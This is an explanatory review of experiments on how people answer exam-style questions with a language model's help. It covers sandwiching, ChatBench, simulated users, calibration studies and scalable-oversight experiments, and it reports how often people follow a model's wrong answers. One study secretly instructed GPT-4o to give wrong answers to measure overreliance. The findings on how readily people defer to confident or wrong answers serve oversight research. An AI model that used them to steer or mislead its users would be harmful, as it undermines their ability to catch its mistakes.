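The observed score was 75.4%. This matches the score expected if participants only answered what they knew and copied the rest, but the match is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems.

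The prediction depends on which model score goes into the formula. The score with five examples gives a prediction of 78.3%, and the score with the best of 20 written attempts gives 80.4%. Participants could ask the model for reasoning and try again after a reset, so they may have had access to better answers than it gave without examples. If 80.4% is the right prediction, participants scored about five points below it. They may have trusted their own knowledge too much, or abandoned correct answers that the model had given them.

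Even if the rule described the participants' behaviour perfectly, agreement to within 0.2 points would be luck. The observed score has a margin of error of at least four points, and the prediction is also uncertain because it relies on an unaided score from 400 answers.

A quite different way of using the model leads to the same prediction. Suppose participants know only 14.4% of the answers outright, but can rule out two wrong options on every other question. Without the model, they guess between the remaining two, so their score is again 57.2%. With the model, they accept its answer unless they have ruled it out, in which case they guess between the remaining two.

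If the model's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, these participants catch two-thirds of its mistakes on the questions they don't know, and their guess corrects half of those. The calculation is

score on questions they don't know = 0.572 + 0.428 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 71.5%

predicted assisted score = 0.144 + 0.856 × 0.715 = 75.6%

The two predictions are identical, and would be for any unaided score of at least 50% and any model score. People who follow the deferral rule never judge the model's answers, but people who rule out options reject the model's answer on about a quarter of all questions, which is a modest form of oversight. An average score cannot show which approach the 2022 participants used, if either.

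Telling them apart requires a record of what each person thought before talking to the model and what the model would have answered by itself. Recchia and colleagues collected both in their own experiment, with questions that few participants could answer from what they already knew.

### Repeating the experiment with current models

Bowman and colleagues set out to show that sandwiching experiments were practical with the models and tests that existed in 2022. This required participants to do poorly alone and much better with the model, and they did. The results showed that people with little special training could combine their knowledge with a model's through a chat window, at a time when few people had ever chatted with one. The researchers explicitly did not conclude that ordinary conversation would be enough to oversee more capable systems. The scores also could not establish whether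 participants could recognise a mistake in a subject they knew nothing about.

The same experiment with a leading model would no longer be a sandwiching experiment, because such models score about as high on MMLU as the estimate for experts. MMLU-Pro offers only a little more headroom. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that leading models have scored above 87% on MMLU-Pro.

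Researchers could still repeat the experiment with a small open model, since several score between 50% and 70% on MMLU, much like the 2022 assistant. This would be a useful check on the original result, which came from only four participants. Researchers would learn little about stronger models, whose mistakes are harder for ordinary participants to correct.

Harder questions would restore the gap between the model and the experts. On HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scores 68%, and most people know almost none of the answers. Under the deferral rule, people with K near zero should score no higher than the model alone, so a clear gain would be much better evidence of skilled questioning than the 2022 result was. Such a gain would also be much harder to achieve, because participants would have to find mistakes about obscure facts without knowing the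 subject.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), by other researchers, keeps the sandwiching design but doesn't use an exam. Its participants lack the expertise to develop software themselves, and they can't fully specify what they want from the model or reliably check what it produces. Experts judge how closely the result matches the user's intention, whereas the 2022 experiment used an answer key.

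## Experiments that turned MMLU questions into conversations

The 2022 sandwiching experiment had four MMLU participants and one model, so it could not show how the result depends on the model or the subject. Two other experiments had hundreds of participants and more than one model. In both, a model's score when answering alone did not reliably predict how well people did with its help.

### HALIE's 30 questions

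HALIE, a 2022 project on how people use language models, covered five kinds of task, including a quiz of 30 MMLU questions. Six questions came from each of five subjects: global facts, nutrition, US foreign policy, college chemistry and "miscellaneous". Each of the 342 participants from Mechanical Turk answered ten questions, five with a model and five without. The model received only the participant's latest message, not the quiz question or its options.

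One question asks what share of people, before Richard Nixon resigned, thought he should be removed from office. The options are 79%, 98%, 33% and 57%. A participant could type in the question as it stood, ask whether 79% was right, or ask about Nixon's approval rating after Watergate. Two people using the same model could therefore get very different help.

Participants scored 69% with TextDavinci, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, but only 48% with Davinci, which lacked that training. They scored 52% with TextBabbage and 54% with Jumbo. People with a model generally did better than people alone or the model alone, but they did not always score highest with the model that scored highest alone. On the nutrition questions, TextBabbage had the lowest score when it answered alone, yet people who used it tied for the highest. With only six questions per subject, this result could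 be due to chance.

Participants also included the answer options in their messages more often as the quiz went on. One Davinci user got better replies by typing the start of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", than by asking a question. This approach suits a model that only continues text, and users of current chatbots do not need it.

### How ChatBench worked

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions, enough to compare people and models question by question. The set had 95 questions each from elementary and high-school mathematics, 38 from college mathematics, and 84 each from conceptual physics and moral scenarios. All had passed the MMLU-Redux audit. As a second check, the researchers gave the questions to OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, and inspected by hand those it got wrong.

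The main study had 650 participants from Prolific, all in the United States and fluent in English. Chang and colleagues registered their main analyses before collecting data. They randomly assigned each participant to mathematics, physics or moral scenarios, and to either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model from Meta. Both models appeared on screen as "AI Chatbot". Participants answered three questions and an attention check unaided, then nine questions with the chatbot. They earned $5 for about 25 minutes' work, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

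Participants answered the nine chatbot questions in one of two conditions. In the answer-first condition, they answered each question alone, then answered it again with the chatbot. In the direct-to-AI condition, they could use the chatbot from the start. The answer-first condition shows how the chatbot changes a person's answer to a question, but people may use a chatbot differently after they have committed to an answer. The direct-to-AI condition is closer to ordinary use, but comparing unaided and assisted answers to the same question means comparing different people.

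Participants had to send at least one message per question and could send up to 20. They could not copy the text of the question, which made it harder to paste it into another chatbot and imitated the situation of someone who has a question in mind rather than on a screen.

Because the bonus gave people a reason to cheat, Chang and colleagues compared two pilot studies, one with the bonus and one without. Scores were only about three points higher with the bonus. In 63 of 66 cases where a participant replaced a wrong unaided answer with a right one, the new answer matched the chatbot's. These checks make widespread cheating with the bonus unlikely, although they would not detect anyone who looked up answers in the unaided part of both pilots.

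Each model also answered every question alone, 50 times with each of two methods. It had to reply with a single letter in the letter-only method, but could write freely in the free-text method, where GPT-4o extracted its choice.

### Scores by subject

The table gives all scores in per cent. The letter-only scores are those with five worked examples.

| Subject | People unaided | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | Assisted, direct-to-AI | Assisted, answer-first |
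|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | | | | |
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
| High-school mathematics | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| Elementary mathematics | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| High-school mathematics | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
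| College mathematics | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| Conceptual physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

The letter-only scores differed from the assisted scores by an average of 21 points, and the free-text scores differed by 10. Much of the difference between the two methods comes from mathematics, where a model needs to write out its working. Chang and colleagues chose mathematics partly because GPT-4o scored only 48% on high-school mathematics in HELM's letter-only test. It scored 85% on their questions when it could write freely.

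The finding on complementarity can reverse depending on how the model is tested alone. In high-school mathematics, direct-to-AI participants scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o when the model had to answer with a letter, but 15 points lower in the fair comparison, where it could write freely.

The unaided scores also need care, because they differed between the groups and this affects the measured gains. Participants answered the same questions whichever model they later used, yet in college mathematics the GPT-4o group scored 28% unaided and the Llama group 40%. In physics, the GPT-4o group scored nine points higher. These differences go in opposite directions and are probably due largely to chance. In college mathematics, GPT-4o appears to add 24 points and Llama only six to eight. Measured from 34%, the average of the two unaided scores, the gains would be 18 points for GPT-4o and 12 to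 14 for Llama.

Averaged over the five subjects, people with GPT-4o scored 75% in both conditions, compared with 55% unaided and 85% for the model alone. They would have scored ten points higher by giving the model each full question and copying its free-text answer. People with Llama scored 67% in the direct-to-AI condition and 70% in the answer-first condition, compared with 58% unaided and 61% for Llama alone.

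Much of the apparent complementarity in the Llama averages comes from moral scenarios, where people scored 79% without help and Llama scored 49%. The best strategy there was to ignore Llama, and participants did slightly worse with it than without it, though the drop is within the margin of error. Someone who ignored Llama on moral scenarios and copied it in the other four subjects would have averaged 67%, the same as the direct-to-AI group. There was no single subject where assisted people had a statistically significant lead over both the model and unaided people.

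GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 25 points when the models answered alone to nine points in the direct-to-AI condition and five in the answer-first condition. People using GPT-4o got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly alone, while people using Llama made up for some of its mistakes. Chang and colleagues say a result like this could affect which model a developer deploys, since a small model that runs on the user's device may be nearly as useful as a large one.

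For individual questions, the model's free-text accuracy only weakly predicted how accurate people were when using it. The two correlated at 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. The correlation between the model's accuracy and the improvement over unaided people was lower, at about 0.26. Even a formula that used both the unaided and the model-alone accuracy of each question gave predictions that correlated with assisted accuracy at only 0.55 to 0.63.

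The measured correlation is weak partly because noise lowers it. The main study has fewer than four assisted answers per question for each model and condition. If the true accuracy on a question is 75%, an estimate from four answers has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Chang and colleagues checked the effect of this noise by simulating people who performed exactly like the model alone. With the same small samples, the correlation was still between 0.88 and 0.94. People with a model therefore do differ from the model alone in which questions they get right, but the true correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.45.

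In the answer-first condition, participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who starts with 60 right answers out of 100 would gain about 22, lose six, and finish with about 76.

### Missing information and rescued answers

In only 34% of ChatBench conversations, the participant's first real message was a near-exact rephrasing of the question, the chatbot answered, and the participant chose its answer. Most conversations would have followed this pattern if a test of the model alone were a good stand-in for ordinary use. Chang and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-4o label the conversations.

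To find out how conversations lose points, they looked at questions that a model got right in all 50 free-text attempts but that a participant using it got wrong. There were more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama:

| What the chatbot gave the participant | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

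In most of these failures, then, the participant never saw the right answer. In the clinical experiments that Campagner and colleagues analysed, by contrast, the AI's diagnosis appeared automatically, and doctors lost points mainly by ignoring good advice. In ChatBench, participants had to ask the model for advice. In 69% of the failures with GPT-4o and 58% of those with Llama, their first message did not closely rephrase the question. Often they asked a related question that left out something essential.

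One ChatBench question shows how a small omission can cost a point. A bag has 4 red and 6 blue marbles. Someone draws a marble, does not put it back, and draws a second. The candidate must find the probability that both are the same colour, and the options are 1/8, 8/15, 1/15 and 7/15. After a red marble, 3 of the 9 remaining marbles are red, and after a blue one, 5 of the 9 are blue. So the probability is

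(4/10 × 3/9) + (6/10 × 5/9) = 42/90 = 7/15

Suppose a participant types: "A bag has 4 red and 6 blue marbles. I pick one and then another. What's the chance they're the same colour?" The message leaves open whether the first marble goes back into the bag. If the model assumes that it does, the calculation becomes

(4/10)² + (6/10)² = 52/100 = 13/25

The arithmetic is correct, but 13/25 is not one of the options. A participant who picks the nearest option will choose 8/15, which is the probability that the two colours differ. A more careful participant might reread the question and tell the model that the first marble stays out. The model could also prevent the mistake by asking whether the first marble is put back.

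The ban on copying must have made such omissions more common. Someone who can paste a question into a chatbot will not leave out half of it, and pasting would achieve roughly the free-text score. The ten-point gap between GPT-4o and the people using it is therefore partly due to retyping. The gap may still be realistic for people asking about their own lives, since nobody has written those questions out for them.

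Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that participants answered correctly while using a model that, on its own, got them right in fewer than 10% of its attempts. The chatbot gave the correct answer in 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama, so the participant's wording may have helped it. In about one in ten of these conversations, the chatbot first gave a wrong or unclear answer and later reached the right one.

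In the rest, the participant chose the right option without the chatbot supplying it. Some of these participants must have recognised a mistake, but others will have guessed. Participants overruled a wrong final answer more successfully with Llama than with GPT-4o, which is one reason the gap between the models narrowed.

Knowing when to overrule a chatbot depends partly on knowing one's own strengths. Before each question, participants rated their confidence that they could approach it. Within a subject, higher confidence went with higher unaided accuracy. The ratings were less reliable across subjects. People who were very confident about a physics question did slightly worse than people who were somewhat confident about an elementary mathematics question.

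### Is working with AI a separate skill?

If results depend heavily on what people type, some people may be better at using a chatbot than their own knowledge would suggest. Riedl and Weidmann estimated people's ability alone and their ability with AI separately. They used existing data on the same two models as ChatBench, and the data are probably ChatBench's own, so their findings should not count as independent confirmation.

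Treating the two abilities as separate improved the predictions by about five standard errors, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. People who solved problems well alone still scored highest with AI, but weaker solvers gained the most. Simply copying the model's answers would produce the same pattern, because people who know less have more to gain from them.

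Riedl and Weidmann connect skill at working with AI to theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. People with stronger theory of mind did better with AI but no better alone. The same person also got better replies from the chatbot at moments when they took more account of its perspective. This fits the marble example, where a good user realises that the model cannot see the screen and must be told that the first marble stays out.

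The evidence on how much theory of mind people need is weaker. For people with a theory-of-mind score of zero, the estimated benefit of using AI was −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. If those numbers are on the log-odds scale that such models usually use, the upper end would raise a 50% score to 67%. The result is compatible with no benefit, a large benefit or real harm. A correlation also doesn't show that teaching people to take the model's perspective would raise their scores.

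Their estimated gains of 29 points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama are well above the raw ChatBench gains of 20 points and 8 to 12 points, respectively, perhaps partly because they adjusted for difficulty. The raw gains are easier to interpret for someone who wants to know how many more MMLU questions people answer correctly.

### Simulated users

Recruiting hundreds of people for each new model is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with a second language model that plays the user. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *IQA-EVAL*, did this with HALIE's quiz. They told a model that it was "mimicking a human", gave it an MMLU question, and had it ask the assistant one smaller question at a time until it chose an answer. Accuracy depended heavily on which model played the user:

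| User | With TextDavinci | With TextBabbage | With Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 83% | 67% |
| Claude | 67% | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 47% | 53% |

GPT-4 overestimated people's scores by 18 to 31 points. This is probably because it could already answer many of the questions, and an instruction to act like a human does not remove that ability. Claude and GPT-3.5 came closer, but both did better with Davinci than with TextBabbage, while people did slightly worse with Davinci. With 30 questions, a difference of a few points is only one or two answers.

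Chang and colleagues instead trained GPT-4o on real conversations to simulate a user. They divided the user's job into two steps. In the first, the simulator reads an MMLU question and writes an opening message. In the second, it reads the conversation so far and either chooses an answer or writes another message. A real conversation with three messages from the participant provides four training examples, one for each message and one for the final choice. Chang and colleagues trained the simulator on conversations about 237 questions, then had it hold ten new conversations with each model about each of the other 159 questions.

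They compared the simulator's accuracy on each test question with that of real participants, and did the same for other ways of predicting it:

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 31 points | 0.21 | 40 points |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| IQA-EVAL's simulator | 0.50 | 18 points | 0.43 | 22 points |
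| Two-step simulator, untrained | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Two-step simulator, trained | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Training the simulator raised the correlation by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. Before training, the simulator failed to reproduce human mistakes, so it got far more questions right every time than real participants did. But an untrained simulator is a weak baseline, and for Llama, the trained simulator's correlation was only slightly higher than that of the free-text score, which requires no simulated user. The trained simulator's average error was also large, at 15 to 17 points per question, and Chang and colleagues tested it only on questions from the subjects it had trained on.

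Later work on other tasks helps explain why untrained simulators do too well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when something went wrong. A user who supplies every detail at the start avoids the kind of omission that lowered ChatBench participants' scores.

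Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed its instructions when told to act as a user, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed as natural. A conversation passed if at least one of three programs that distinguish real users from simulated ones classified its user as real. The researchers also trained their own simulator, rewarding it both for conveying the user's request and for being classified as real by a detector that they kept updating. Of its conversations, 46.2% were both complete and natural, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

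*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large differences between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing. A mixture of simulators with different habits was closer to real users than each was alone, which suggests that a single simulator represents too narrow a range of people.

These weaknesses affect studies that reuse ChatBench. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used simulated ChatBench conversations to test four techniques for improving a model's theory of mind, or its understanding of the user. Two techniques used prompts and two used further training. All four had raised the models' scores on standard theory-of-mind tests, but none significantly raised overall accuracy on ChatBench, where the changes ranged from a gain of 0.25 points to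 a loss of 1.76. One form of training lowered Llama's physics score by 6.55 points, the only statistically significant change in any subject.

The simulated users in this experiment still outscored real people when working with the stronger model. With unmodified GPT-4o, they scored 69% in college mathematics and 80% in high-school mathematics, compared with 52% and 70–73% for ChatBench's real participants. With Llama, the simulated and real scores were close in most subjects. Gong and colleagues recruited 100 real people, but only for conversations about emotional support and similar topics. A model that is better at guessing missing information would help most with users who leave things out, so testing it on simulated users who give fuller information could hide a real benefit.

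### Older models, paid participants and assigned questions

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. Participants would have fewer errors to correct, so the small signs of complementarity with Llama would probably disappear. Incomplete messages could still cause losses, because even a model that makes no mathematical errors cannot know whether a marble went back into the bag if the participant leaves that out. A newer model might ask, or give both answers and explain the difference, but ChatBench cannot show how often that would happen or how participants would respond.

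The five ChatBench subjects are also a narrow sample of MMLU's 57. Three are mathematics, and none mainly tests specialised facts, as anatomy, law and virology do. A question about the origin of the hyoid bone involves little reasoning for a participant to check, and it is short enough to retype without leaving anything out. In such subjects, people could both introduce and catch fewer errors.

Participants answered 13 questions in a row and earned 10 cents per correct answer. Such a small payment is a weak reason to question a plausible reply, and people who need an answer for their own work might be more careful. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have behaved differently from people who wanted to know the answers.

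The ChatBench researchers also had to assign the questions so that they could compare people with the model on the same ones. A participant given a question about drawing marbles from a bag had to notice the words "not replaced" and recognise that they mattered, whereas someone drawing the marbles would know whether the first one went back. On the other hand, participants had four options to check an answer against, which people with their own questions rarely have.

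The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls tests like ChatBench "centaurized" because they adapt an existing benchmark for teams of people and AI. Tasks designed for such teams from the start are harder to set up but can better reflect real work.

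## Experiments on whether people can tell when the model is wrong

An assisted score depends on how often the model is right, and on how well people do when it is right and when it is wrong. If the model is right on a share m of the questions, then

assisted score = m × (people's score when the model is right) + (1 − m) × (people's score when the model is wrong)

A better model can raise the overall score even if people get worse at noticing its mistakes. To measure whether people notice them, researchers have asked participants how likely an answer is to be right, or split the results by whether the model was right.

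### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people questions with a model's explanation of its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants could not ask the model anything. The study recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, and each judged 40 answers. For 200 of them, the questions came from MMLU and the answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and they chose an answer themselves after judging the model's. The other 101 judged short answers to trivia questions from GPT-4o mini.

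The researchers compared people's confidence in each answer with the model's own. For MMLU, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other three. Participants never saw this number. Two measures show how well each kind of confidence matched whether the answer was correct.

Calibration error is again the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but Steyvers and colleagues, unlike Bowman and colleagues in 2022, gave more weight to confidence levels with more answers:

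calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose someone is 90% sure of 30 answers, of which 18 are right, and 60% sure of another 10, of which 6 are right. The error is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.225.

Discrimination is the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Someone who is 90% confident in every right answer and 80% confident in every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

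| Whose confidence | Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | Calibration error, PaLM 2 | Discrimination, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| People's, with ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| People's, with wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 | 0.225 | 0.652 |

With ordinary explanations, people were mostly too confident and only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who rated their knowledge of a subject above 50% did no better than the rest. On the trivia questions, the calibration gap was much smaller (0.141 for the model and 0.165 for people), but people were just as poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

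Some of the overconfidence on MMLU may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the model's whole range of confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-3.5 was right on 63% of all MMLU test questions but only 55% of those in the sample, so a participant with an accurate idea of its usual performance would still have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination, which more likely comes from the prompt. It gave the model its own answer and told it to explain that answer, without asking it to mention any uncertainty.

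### Longer and less certain explanations

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues combined three levels of stated certainty with three response lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The shortest responses, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine words.

Participants were more confident in an answer when the model's wording was more certain or its explanation was longer. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones.

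The last row of the table is a simulation based on these ratings. The researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence, for instance "I am not sure" when GPT-3.5's confidence was 65% or less. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, so the improvement was a little over half of that shown in the table.

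The model's reasons for doubt could be wrong. In one question, a moving cart hits a second cart and sticks to it, and the correct answer is that both then have the same velocity. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to explain why it was unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by naming a different option as correct. A reader would do better to notice that the model sounded unsure than to follow its reasons.

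### Why better judgement did not raise the score

Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52% on the same questions, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's judgement of the model but did not make their own answers more accurate.

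With four options, suspecting a mistake is rarely enough to gain a point. Suppose the model's answer has a chance p of being right and the participant knows nothing about the other three options. Keeping the model's answer scores p points on average, and switching to another at random scores (1 − p)/3. Switching raises the expected score only if p is below 25%. A participant who correctly judges that an answer has a 40% chance of being right should still choose it, so they get the same MMLU score as someone who trusted the model completely. Outside an exam, they could respond to the same doubt by consulting an expert or putting off a decision.

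### Conversations about law, medicine and Lojban

Doubting the model is more useful when a question has only two options, because a participant who knows that the model is wrong also knows the right answer. Recchia and colleagues used such questions in two experiments on subjects that few participants knew: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language with a strictly logical grammar.

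In Study 1, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions, one per subject. They gave a probability for each option, talked to a model for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. The instructions recommended techniques that participants had praised in 2022, such as resetting the conversation to look for contradictions. Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. The researchers chose each participant's four questions so that the model had answered exactly three correctly when asked directly beforehand.

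The paper's introduction to Study 1 attributes the 75% accuracy and the paired arguments to GPT-4, but an appendix attributes both to GPT-3.5. The conversations were with GPT-3.5, according to both the 2025 paper and the shorter version that Recchia and colleagues published in 2026. The introduction probably names GPT-4 by mistake, since Study 2 used that model. If GPT-4 had supplied the reference answers, the questions labelled "model wrong" would be the ones GPT-4 got wrong, rather than the ones the participants' own model got wrong.

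People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly below the model's 75%. Guessing between two options is right half the time, so a score of 55% suggests that people knew about 10% of the answers. The deferral rule would then have given them 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75 = 77.5%, which is higher than the 71% they reached after the conversation.

The model had been wrong on one question for each participant, or 192 in all, and participants answered 72 of these correctly (37.5%). A coin toss would have done better. Together with the overall 71%, this implies that they scored about 82% when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see what had happened:

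- In 40, the participant had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both.
- In 20, the model had given the right answer this time.
- In the other 12, the participant had learned nothing useful (six), apparently clicked the wrong option (four), already known the answer (one) or looked it up against the rules (one).

Skilled questioning therefore explains at most 40 of the 192 cases, about one in five. Those successes also depended on the model contradicting itself, which a model with a consistent false belief would not do.

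People who read arguments for both options scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who did not, but the study found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong. This comparison was not part of the registered plan, but the difference was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. It had little effect on the overall score because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 16 points on those would add only four points overall.

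The arguments also made people's probabilities slightly less accurate overall. People who had not seen them relied more on the model, and since it was usually right, their confidence was usually justified. A group that defers more to the model can therefore score better on calibration.

### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

Participants in Study 1 spent a median of about seven minutes per question and could not check anything online. Study 2 gave people more time, more money and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, they read a fixed answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, without using any other AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The freelancers gave their probabilities three times: before reading GPT-4's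 answer, after reading it and after their research.

One question asks which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku* on the grounds that *krixa* means "scream". Half of the freelancers also saw six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer. For this question, the first was to look up the two words.

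The suggestions did not help. People who saw them scored 73%, compared with 74% for people who did not. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right and, to a lesser degree, when it was wrong. The freelancers' notes suggest this was because many of them treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. One, who had understood only parts of a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

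The questions may partly explain this result. If the easiest web pages to find support the same wrong answer that GPT-4 gave, someone who had never seen its answer could also become more confident in it. With only 12 questions, a few misleading ones could affect the result considerably. A better test would have a random half of the participants do their research before seeing the model's answer.

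Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The scores of those 106 were bunched around 75%, the score someone would get by always copying GPT-4. The group of ten was small and not randomly assigned, so the comparison can't show that seeing the answers held back people who were good at researching the questions, but the narrow spread in the 106 people's scores fits with people relying heavily on GPT-4.

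Bonuses made little difference in either study. In Study 2, the last 39 participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer but scored about the same as the others. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about other approaches to scalable oversight.

### Newer evidence on overreliance

The questions a model gets wrong are often hard for people too, so people's low scores on them don't prove the model misled anyone. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) avoided this problem by deciding at random when the AI would be wrong. They used seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

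People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the AI solved 71.0% when it was instructed to be right and 31.5% when it was instructed to be wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. Access to the AI therefore raised accuracy by 25 points in the first case and lowered it by 14 in the second. Reporting only the average, about 51%, would have shown a gain of about five points and obscured this difference. Access also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

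When people did consult the AI, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but the 79.8% overstates how often people gave up their own judgement. The AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of on their own, so some participants would have given them anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not remove the effect.

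Confident wording adds to the problem. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied on 65% of answers that contained expressions of certainty. It multiplies such rates by how often a model is wrong while sounding certain to estimate the risk that someone will rely on a confident mistake, which was nearly 10% for GPT-4o. This assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong, so the risk is lower for anyone who can spot some of the mistakes.

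Answers are harder to score as right or wrong when people write text instead of choosing an option. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible false claims in a model's responses and measured how much the claims influenced participants' finished work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that existing measures of overreliance fit conversational models poorly, partly because these models produce complex text and people use them for many purposes.

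### What to report besides accuracy

Suppose two groups each answer 100 four-option questions with help from a model that gets 75 right. One group copies every answer. The other judges the answers well, rejecting 20 of the 25 wrong ones and only 10 of the 75 right ones. When it rejects a wrong answer, it finds the right one half the time.

| | Group that always copies | Group that judges well |
|---|---|---|
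| Right answers kept (of 75) | 75 | 65 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 25) | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong answers replaced with the right one | 0 | 10 |
| Assisted score | 75% | 75% |

The scores are identical, but they would differ with another model. If each group kept behaving the same way with a model that was right on half the questions, the copiers would score 50% and the careful group 63%. With a model that was right on 90%, the copiers would score 90% and the careful group 82%. An assisted score from one model is therefore a poor guide to how the same people would do with another.

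Splitting the results by whether the model was right reveals the difference. The copiers follow 100% of both right and wrong answers, while the careful group follows 87% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Real participants have been much closer to the copiers. Shaw and Nave report their rates directly, and the other two rows follow from totals in the papers:

| Experiment | Followed the model when it was right | Followed the model when it was wrong |
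|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, MMLU | about 86% | about 78% |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | about 82% | 62.5% |
| Shaw and Nave, when people consulted the AI | 92.7% | 79.8% |

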